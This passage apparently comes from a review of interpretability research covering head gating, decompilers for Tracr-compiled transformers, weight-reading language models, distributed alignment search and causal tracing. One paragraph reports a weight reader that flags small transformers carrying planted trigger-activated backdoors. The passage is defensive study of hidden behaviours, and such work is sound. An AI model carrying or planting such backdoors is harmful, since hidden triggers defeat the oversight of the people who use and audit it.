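The gates have only one number per head, so they are far less able to learn the task themselves than a large probe or AP-MAE. Training them requires no labels beyond the correct text and takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

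Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each model and task. In the table, a head counts as having a role if its score is at least 0.5, and ranges cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating with at least one seed | Facilitating with all ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
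| Commonsense questions | 27.4% | 64.6% | 57–75% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 74–81% | 18.3–38.3% |

Mathematics appears to need more of the heads, and to need more of them consistently. For syntax, about 70% of heads were facilitating with at least one seed, but hardly any were with all ten. Almost no head was consistently interfering on any task.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. If two heads can each supply the same information, the pressure to close gates will shut off one head, and the random seed can decide which. The surviving head is labelled facilitating and the other irrelevant, though another seed could reverse the labels. This fits the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. A map from a single run therefore shows one set of heads that can do the task, but there may be several.

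Two checks support the scores. First, when Nam and colleagues switched off heads in order of their scores, the probability of the correct text fell for facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant ones and rose for interfering ones. They set the other gates to their G⁺ values, so this check applies to that configuration. Second, heads that activation patching had identified as important on simpler tasks had higher facilitation scores than the rest. Here they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, because any single run might have left that head out.

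Like a SHAP map, the gates do not show what a head computes. Nam and colleagues narrow down what heads do by training gates to preserve the model's performance on one version of a task while making it fail at another. One version gave ten worked examples, and the other gave an instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates trained to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy on that version only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates trained to preserve instruction-following worked less well, because they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on partly different heads, though how cleanly they separate varies by task.

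Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used the same kind of gates to reduce confident mistakes. They looked for heads that support confident wrong answers and heads that do not support confident right ones, then switched off a few, typically six to eight. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this made confidence match accuracy better on multiple-choice questions while largely preserving accuracy. They typically chose the heads using fewer than 50 examples. Given how much the roles vary between seeds, another run might well pick different heads. They call a head "interfering" when its two gate values differ, which is closer to what Nam and colleagues call "irrelevant".

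### Operations that span several heads

Using SHAP maps or gates assumes that a single head is a sensible unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found operations that several heads share. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple parts. They trained these parts so that only a few are necessary for any given input, and allowed a part to span several heads.

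In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, no part of the matrices that determine attention weights belonged to a single head. One head looked like a standard *previous-token head*, because it put about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Yet when they removed one part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to those tokens. Removing other parts of the same matrix had no distinguishable effect.

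The same part also combines with another that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text, with different heads attending over different distances. The head that looked like a previous-token head also contributes to this, so that label describes only some of what it does.

This evidence comes from one small model, and the split into parts is only approximate. Removing random subsets of the supposedly unnecessary parts left the model predicting text only as well as the original had after about 27% of its training. If larger models also share operations between heads, a map with one value per head would split one operation across several cells and mix different operations in the same cell.

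## Decompilers tested on transformers whose programs are known

Nobody knows in advance what each head in StarCoder2 or Llama does, so researchers can only check a map of those heads indirectly, such as by zeroing a head and seeing whether performance falls. They can test a reader more directly on a transformer built to carry out a known program, by giving the reader only the weights and comparing its answer with the program. A reader that turns weights back into a program is called a *decompiler*, after software that recovers source code from a compiled application.

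### RASP and Tracr

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. RASP has two types of variable. A sequence has one value per token, and a selector is a grid that marks which positions each position should read, much like an attention pattern. Programs work on them in two main ways:

- An *elementwise* operation calculates a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward block does.
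- *Select* and *aggregate* together do the work of an attention head. Select compares every pair of positions to make a selector. Aggregate averages a sequence's values at the marked positions, so a position that reads the values 10 and 20 receives 15.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. Tracr first works out which operations depend on which and what values each sequence can contain. It then translates elementwise operations into feed-forward blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, and assigns them to layers so that each operation comes after those it depends on. Each sequence gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

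Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

prevs = select the current position and all earlier ones

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The compiled model has two layers. For the input "x a c x", they do the following:

| Block | Operation | Values added to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention | None | – |
| Layer 1, feed-forward | Calculates is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
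| Layer 2, attention | Averages is_x over the tokens so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | None | – |

Two blocks do nothing because every layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, while this program needs them in the opposite order. We know without patching that layer 1 computes is_x and layer 2 uses it. A probe could still read is_x from the embeddings, before either layer has run, because the embeddings identify each token.

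The correct layer for an operation depends on the compiled model, because the program does not specify layers. Tracr assigns them by rules of thumb, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the resulting models often have more layers than they need.

### Training a decompiler

With Tracr, researchers can generate hundreds of thousands of pairs of weights and programs, then train a reader to produce the program from the weights. For *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge, Baker (2023) generated about 900,000 pairs. The generator writes a program one line at a time, choosing a random operation and giving it inputs of the right type from existing variables. It then takes the end of the longest chain of operations as the program's output and deletes every line that doesn't affect the output.

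The reader is a transformer, so the weights have to be given to it as a sequence of tokens. Baker flattened each weight matrix into a list of numbers and cut the list into chunks of up to 512 numbers. Each chunk has a tag for the type of block it came from and a marker if it is the last chunk of its matrix. Baker trained the reader from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture with 774 million parameters. It outputs each line of the program as five tokens: the operation, up to three inputs and the name of the result.

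A program's lines can often be reordered without changing what it does, so a reader could get the program right and still appear wrong. Baker therefore sorted the lines by their distance from the input, and sorted lines at the same distance alphabetically.

On new programs, the reader got 73% of tokens right but only 0.4% of whole programs. The scoring was harsh, because if the reader missed one line, all the later lines were out of place and counted as wrong. Elementwise operations caused the most trouble. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one and puts parallel ones into the same feed-forward block. The reader often output a single operation where the program had several. After merging, the weights may no longer contain the separate steps, so a reader could describe the block correctly and still be marked wrong for not reproducing the source code.

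Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, and colleagues also worked on recovering RASP programs from Tracr models in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024).

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. They chose operations in proportion to how often they occur in hand-written RASP programs, and rejected programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly. The decompiler is based on OpenAI's speech transcription model, Whisper. Its encoder processes the weights, and its decoder writes the program token by token. Each input token holds a whole weight matrix along with labels for its shape, layer, head and function. The input sequences are short because the subject models have only 8 to 42 matrices.

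The reader was tested on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it was given the correct program up to each point and predicted only the next token. In the second, it generated each token from its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

| Result | Given the correct program so far | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
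| Gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's headline figures, over 30% exact recovery and over 70% functional equivalence, come from different columns. Working alone, the reader recovered 26% of programs exactly. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that equivalence was higher when the reader worked alone because it could build on its own choices. If its first line differs from the original but is valid, its second line can follow from that one, while in the other mode the second line has to follow from the original first line.

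The 26% is far above Baker's 0.4%, but the two studies differ in several ways. Baker's programs had up to 15 lines, and the reader predicted all the tokens at once, so it couldn't use earlier tokens to predict later ones. Baker expected that generating them one by one would help.

### Same outputs, different layers

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Such pairs are common among random programs. Thurnherr and Riesen sampled 10,000 programs and found that about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% were exact duplicates.

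The reader's program can differ from the original and still be correct. In one case, the original took the absolute value of a number, while the reader's version replaced negative numbers with zero. The number was a count, so it was never negative, and both versions describe the block correctly.

Other equivalent programs are wrong about the layers. Suppose a decompiler reads the weights of the "x" counter and produces the program in the last column:

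| Block | What the model does | What the decompiler reports (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, feed-forward | Marks tokens that are "x" | Marks tokens that are not "x" |
| Layer 2, attention | Calculates the fraction that are "x" | Calculates the fraction that are not "x" |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | Nothing | Subtracts the fraction from 1 |

The reported program always gives the right output, so it would pass any test of functional equivalence. But it is wrong about all three blocks and assigns a subtraction to a block that does nothing. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find these errors. For "x a c x", layer 1 adds the values 1, 0, 0, 1, but according to the reported program, it should add 0, 1, 1, 0.

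In Thurnherr and Riesen's test, 47% of the reader's programs were equivalent to the original without being identical. They do not say how many of these were wrong about a layer. They could have checked by compiling each one with Tracr and comparing what its blocks write with what the original's write. The 73% may also include some easy cases. Baker's random programs often gave the same output for every input, and any program with that output would count as equivalent. Thurnherr and Riesen do not report how many of their programs did this.

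*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this gap between what a model does and how it is built in another kind of model. Language models wrote code that set a transformer's weights directly for 13 tasks, such as multiplication and sorting. Claude Opus 5.5 then described the best model for each task in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt the model from the description. Every rebuilt model got all 2,000 hidden test examples right, but the rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for models built without a description. The descriptions therefore conveyed a lot about how the originals worked, but accuracy alone could not show whether the rebuilt models worked the same way.

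### From compiled weights to trained ones

Compiled weights are mostly zeros and keep each sequence the program computes in its own dimensions, whereas trained weights are dense and often represent different information in the same dimensions. Tracr also assembles its models from a library of hand-made blocks, so a decompiler can succeed by learning to recognise those blocks. That skill may be useless on a model that learned a different way to do the task.

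To move towards more realistic models, Lindner and colleagues trained one matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions and left all the other weights unchanged. The "x" counter worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14.

The result was more troubling for a program that sorts numbers. In the compiled version, layer 1 works out where each number belongs and layer 2 moves it there. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It seemed to store each target position as a single number, while the original uses a separate dimension for every possible position. Even this limited training had changed how the model worked, so the original program no longer showed exactly what a decompiler should recover.

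Baker trained separate decompilers on compressed models and on what the thesis calls "natural" models. A natural model starts from random weights and learns to reproduce the output of every block in a compiled model.

| Subject models | Number in dataset | Tokens right | Programs with over 90% of tokens right | Programs entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | About 900,000 | 73% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
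| Compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60% | 0.2% | 0% |

Performance fell as the weights became more realistic, but the datasets also shrank, because each compressed or natural model took around 8 to 10 minutes to train. With less data, the decompilers tended to memorise their training examples, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the weights.

Baker considers 60% impressive for models trained from scratch and takes it as a sign that transformers develop the same basic components from different random starting points. However, the natural models were trained to match a compiled model block by block, so the training imposed those components. Baker also did not test a decompiler that never sees the weights. RASP programs have a rigid format and common patterns, so such a decompiler might get many tokens right by guessing, much as a probe can do well on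 a control task by memorising words.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* later made compiled models more realistic in another way, by converting them into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. Still, Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement rather than full validation. A reader that fails these tests is unlikely to work on a large language model, and passing them doesn't guarantee that it will.

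### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks by ordinary training. Their decompiler is a procedure rather than a trained reader, and has three steps:

1. Rewrite the weights as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a variable for each path that information can take through the heads and feed-forward blocks. The rewritten program matches the model exactly if a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling of vectors that normally takes place before each block.
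2. Train gates to remove the parts of the program that have little effect on the output, much as Nam and colleagues did with heads.
3. Replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations, such as "read the previous position", wherever this preserves the model's predictions.

The first step can produce very long programs. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, it produced 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model. Pruning reduced both programs to the same three lines, which average the tokens seen so far and pick the most common one.

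Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it reproduced all of the model's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages where a model could handle the longer inputs. A formal language is a set of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Decompilation failed on the three algorithmic tasks and three languages where no model could handle the longer inputs.

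They conclude that models which generalise to longer inputs often carry out simple programs internally. When the method fails to find a program, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have no short program or the method may have missed it. For nested brackets, the method worked on the models trained for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed on the depth 3 model, where the rescaling could not be replaced with a linear operation. We can infer little from this failure about how that model handles brackets.

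The extracted programs describe layers more closely than a Tracr decompiler's output does, because every variable corresponds to a path through particular heads and blocks. One model had learned to copy strings with no repeated tokens. In its program, the first attention step records the previous token at each position. The second step uses these records to find the next token to copy, which makes it an induction head.

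But the true program of a trained model is unknown, so Huang and colleagues again have to judge the result by the model's behaviour. Pruning finds operations that are sufficient to reproduce the model's predictions, but the model may have other ways to reach them. Different random seeds and pruning settings can give different programs, though these were often similar. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, although some of its parts might be.

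### Language models that read weights

A language model can also read weights. Unlike readers that describe activations in prose, it does not need the subject model to process any input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The researchers don't know what program these transformers follow, but they can calculate the correct output for any weights and input, and they asked the language model to predict it.

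When the reader worked through the feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier could score 45.1% from the block's input alone, because the residual stream carries that input past the block. The reader had apparently learned to ignore the feed-forward weights. They then split the calculation into five passes, one for each matrix multiplication, and used ordinary code to apply the nonlinear steps and connect the passes. Accuracy rose to 99% on new transformers. The reader had learned to multiply by the weights it was given, but the code supplied the order of the layer's operations.

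Some questions about weights can be answered without following the calculation. Kabra and colleagues trained another reader to spot anomalies in weights, then tested it on transformers with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger token sets off. The reader ranked a backdoored transformer as more suspicious than a clean one 81% of the time, though it had seen no backdoors in training. When they instead started training from the reader that had learned to simulate transformers, this fell to 73%.

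General-purpose language models may not need special training to read some weights. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that the best agents could read small networks without running them, but could not yet repair language models by editing their weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much of this ability comes from recognising familiar training data. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools, and had to say what they classified. The classifiers are not transformers, and most results come from a single run. Claude recognised a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal photos. When Ahmed reordered that classifier's outputs, Claude still found which ones belonged together, but it named them according to the standard order and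 got all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle ones. In one session, it argued from 10 of a layer's 78 units that the evidence for cats and dogs was strongest in the top row of the image, but across all 78 units it was strongest in the second row. Kabra and colleagues asked their reader to calculate a network's output for a specific input. Ahmed did not ask Claude to do this, but proposes it as the most direct test of whether Claude can follow a calculation through the layers.

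## Learned searches for the layer that holds a variable

A decompiler has to work out a model's program from its weights, but a researcher who already suspects which algorithm the model follows can write that algorithm down and train a search for the activations that act as its variables. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Like activation patching, DAS copies part of the subject model's state from one run into another, but it learns which part to copy.

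### Swapping part of an activation

Suppose an invented two-layer model receives two numbers and a threshold, and answers whether the sum of the numbers is above the threshold. The researcher's hypothesis is that it follows this algorithm:

sum = first number + second number

answer = "yes" if sum > threshold, otherwise "no"

She takes a *base* input, 3 and 4 with a threshold of 10, and a *source* input, 8 and 6 with a threshold of 20. The correct answer to both is "no". But if she runs the algorithm on the base and replaces the sum with the one from the source, the algorithm compares 14 with 10 and answers "yes". If the model follows the algorithm, she should be able to copy some part of its activations from the source run to the base run and change the model's answer to "yes" too.

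Layer 1 of the invented model spreads the sum and the threshold over two neurons:

neuron 1 = 0.6 × sum − 0.8 × threshold

neuron 2 = 0.8 × sum + 0.6 × threshold

The base gives (−3.8, 11.6) and the source gives (−7.6, 23.2). Neither neuron alone holds the sum, but a rotation separates the two quantities, turning these states into (7, 10) and (14, 20). Copying the 14 into the base gives (14, 10), and rotating back gives (0.4, 17.2). Layer 2 does the comparison and keeps only the answer.

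| What she copies from the source | State after copying | Model's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 1 | (−7.6, 11.6) | no | yes |
| Layer 1, neuron 2 | (−3.8, 23.2) | no | yes |
| Layer 1, the sum after rotation | (0.4, 17.2) | yes | yes |
| Layer 2, everything | "no" | no | yes |

No rotation can rescue the swap at layer 2, because both runs contain only "no" there.

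In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance. DAS learns a rotation matrix R and makes the swap as follows:

new activation = R⁻¹ × [R × base activation, with k of its numbers taken from R × source activation]

For many pairs of inputs, DAS makes this swap, runs the rest of the subject model, and adjusts R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's answer. The subject model's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and k, and repeats the training for other choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k as well. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

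IIA = swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps

### What the first searches found

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small three-layer feed-forward network. The network received four objects and had to output whether the first two were related in the same way as the last two, so AABB and ABCD count as true and ABCC as false. The table compares three algorithms that solve this task, for a network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest swap tested. Guessing would score about 0.50.

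| Variables in the hypothesised algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These results are the best of three runs, scored on the training data. Still, the contrast between the algorithms is informative, because the same search with the same freedom failed to find the first object anywhere. The rotation also mattered, since an exhaustive search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 0.60 for the two matches.

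They then applied DAS to the 12-layer BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half the pairs contained a negation. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. With 256 dimensions per variable, IIA was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11.

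Geiger and colleagues concluded that layer 9 of BERT holds a record of both words rather than the relation between them, even though the first rotation seems to show that BERT has computed the relation by that layer. A second rotation could split the "relation" into two parts that identified the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. In the equality network, they could not split the match between two objects in this way.

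The invented model has the same problem. If its embeddings stored 3 and 4 as plain quantities in one vector, DAS could find the direction along which their total varies. Swapping the value along that direction would change 3 and 4 to 6.5 and 7.5, and the model would answer "yes". The swap would succeed even though no layer had yet added the numbers. A successful swap is therefore evidence that later layers respond to a variable, but not that an earlier layer has computed it.

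### A second transformer that chooses what to swap

DAS has to search separately for each concept, and in a transformer the researcher must also decide which token positions to change. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second transformer to choose the positions and directions from a description in words. Given "the country of a city", the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", HyperDAS works in four steps:

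1. It turns the description into a vector, drawing on the subject model's activations for both prompts at every layer.
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It converts the vector from step 1 into another vector, v, and uses this to reflect a shared set of directions R′ into a set for this concept: R = R′ × [I − 2vvᵀ ÷ (vᵀv)]. The reflection keeps the directions at right angles to each other.
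4. It swaps the activations' components along those directions, and the subject model completes the base prompt with "France".

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama3-8B, where it swaps 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in an activation. The researcher still chooses the layer. When the team ran HyperDAS on every second layer for facts about cities, it did best at around layer 15 of 32.

They tested it on *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating an entity's attributes. When Vienna's country is swapped for Paris's, the model should place Vienna in France but still give its language as German. The *cause* score is the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute correctly, and the *isolation* score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. They compared it with multi-task DAS, which trains for both goals and was the best method in *RAVEL*'s own experiments.

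| Type of entity | Multi-task DAS, cause / isolation | HyperDAS, cause / isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |
| Average of both scores | 76.0 | 84.7 |

A method that never changed anything would average 50, so the lead of 8.7 points is substantial. HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation for a single attribute. These figures are for using a separate HyperDAS for each type of entity, while a single one for all five types averaged 80.7.

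Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful reader might inject information into the subject model instead of finding what is there. They therefore hid from HyperDAS which attribute the base prompt asked about, because it could otherwise learn to make an effective swap only when the answer was supposed to change. They also penalised it for copying one source token to many base tokens, and at test time forced it to pair tokens one to one. Without forced one-to-one pairing, HyperDAS scored about 94% whether the penalty was absent, moderate or excessive. With the excessive penalty, however, it was blending activations from the whole source prompt, and it failed completely once it had to pair individual tokens.

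Some of HyperDAS's behaviour is hard to reconcile with finding a stored concept. If a concept has a location, HyperDAS should read and write it in the same place, but for cities with three tokens, it usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-last. At layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in structured prompts, though nobody had known attributes to be stored there. When Sun and colleagues made it treat the two prompts symmetrically, its average score fell from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above that of multi-task DAS. Most of its lead therefore seems to depend on being free to read in one place and write in another.

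### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

DAS looks only for rotations, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, allows any invertible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is empty. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

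- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is always an invertible map for which every swap between real inputs gives the algorithm's answer. Roughly, this is because the activations identify both inputs, so the map can encode whatever information about them the algorithm uses and send each swapped combination to an activation that produces the required output. In effect, the map computes the answer, and the network only converts the resulting activation into an output.

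Pimentel and colleagues also rely on the second assumption when they argue that a perfect probe is equally accurate at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, this assumption almost always holds for untrained transformers. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output. The theorem does not apply to layer 2 of the invented model because many different inputs leave that layer in the state "no", which violates the second assumption.

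To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. With rotations, IIA again fell sharply by layer 3. With the flexible map, it was close to perfect at every layer for both algorithms based on matches, so the test no longer singled out a layer. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% at layer 1. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% even with flexible maps, they suspect because these maps were still not powerful enough.

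They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable, the order in which the names appear, to choose the name. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size.

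The largest model began to get the task right only at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout. A rotation's IIA followed the model's own performance and approached a perfect score only at the end. This favours rotations, but Sutter and colleagues could not turn it into a formal argument. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

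### Interpretable features in untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, even though they don't require a hypothesised algorithm. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on layers of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

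A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict which tokens in other text would activate it. In the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model. They were hardly better than chance when each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred. Random layers apparently preserve enough information about individual tokens to make their features easy to describe. In the smallest models, the random copies scored worse than the trained ones, so the scores are sometimes informative.

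In the trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies mostly responded to one token or a few. A description such as "the word 'bank'" can therefore be accurate about when a feature is active without revealing anything the model has learned to do. This experiment concerns the content of activations rather than their causal role, but comparison with an untrained model is useful for studying both.

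### Limiting the map and changing the test

One reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest a linear map if there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also limits how much a linear map can stretch a vector. But like a linear probe, a linear map misses variables stored in other ways, and there is no agreed way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper, and the debate over weak and strong probes did not settle it either.

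Even a rotation can connect things that are unrelated in the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are". An extra neuron is added that records whether the subject is male or female but sends its output nowhere. A researcher then tests the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb.

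Suppose a gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model answers "is" when the value along a second direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so both have a value of −0.5 along the second direction. DAS can choose the diagonal between the two directions. Swapping the diagonal component from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt changes (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model answers "are". The swap turns a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number, even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

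A variable found in this way is a *parasite feature*. Sutter and Yao's group also used linear maps to find parasite features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They note a counterargument to earlier examples, that an intervention isn't necessarily wrong just because it uses directions the model ignores. That seems right if the goal is only to control the output, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which variables the model uses.

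A stricter test evaluates the map on inputs that differ from those in training. When Sutter and Minder's group trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The same kind of map had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, so holding out a random share of the data isn't enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also argue that the choice of permissible maps is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. They point out that philosophers faced the same difficulty with early theories according to which a physical system performs a computation whenever some mapping between their states exists. Critics argued that these theories were trivial, and many philosophers then adopted stricter ones.

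Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models, like the one Li and colleagues made for their probes on GPT-2. Geiger and Wu's group had already tried this with rotations on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA on small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The comparison detects maps that score well without using anything the model learned, but it may miss parasite features, because an untrained model has no learned direction for choosing "is" or "are" that a map could exploit.

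### Where a fact is and where to change it

If an intervention shows which layer holds a fact, that layer might seem the best place to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with *causal tracing*. This form of activation patching adds random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, then restores activations from the intact run and measures how far the right answer recovers:

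tracing effect = P(right answer | noise, with activations restored) − P(right answer | noise)

With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used the editing method ROME to change one layer's feed-forward weights to make the model give a chosen false answer.

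At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

These percentages may exaggerate the contrast, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise, which is the task most like tracing.

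Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present during a run, while an edit at another layer may override that information. This is plausible because a layer can add a strong signal for "Paris" to the residual stream whether or not the model normally retrieves "Rome" at that layer.

Later studies have not restored a reliable link between tracing effects and editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact, so even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict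 theirs.

The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris peaked at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third prompt. Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, as in *Moir* (2026), which selects a range of six layers rather than one.

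### What a successful swap establishes

A high IIA supports the claim that, for inputs like those tested, changing one part of the activations at that layer changes the output as the algorithm predicts. A probe's accuracy cannot support this causal claim. To say that the model itself uses the variable, the researcher also needs evidence that the learned map is not computing the variable and that the search has not found a parasite feature. The most useful evidence is that the result holds on new kinds of input, and that the same search fails on an untrained copy of the model and for rival algorithms.

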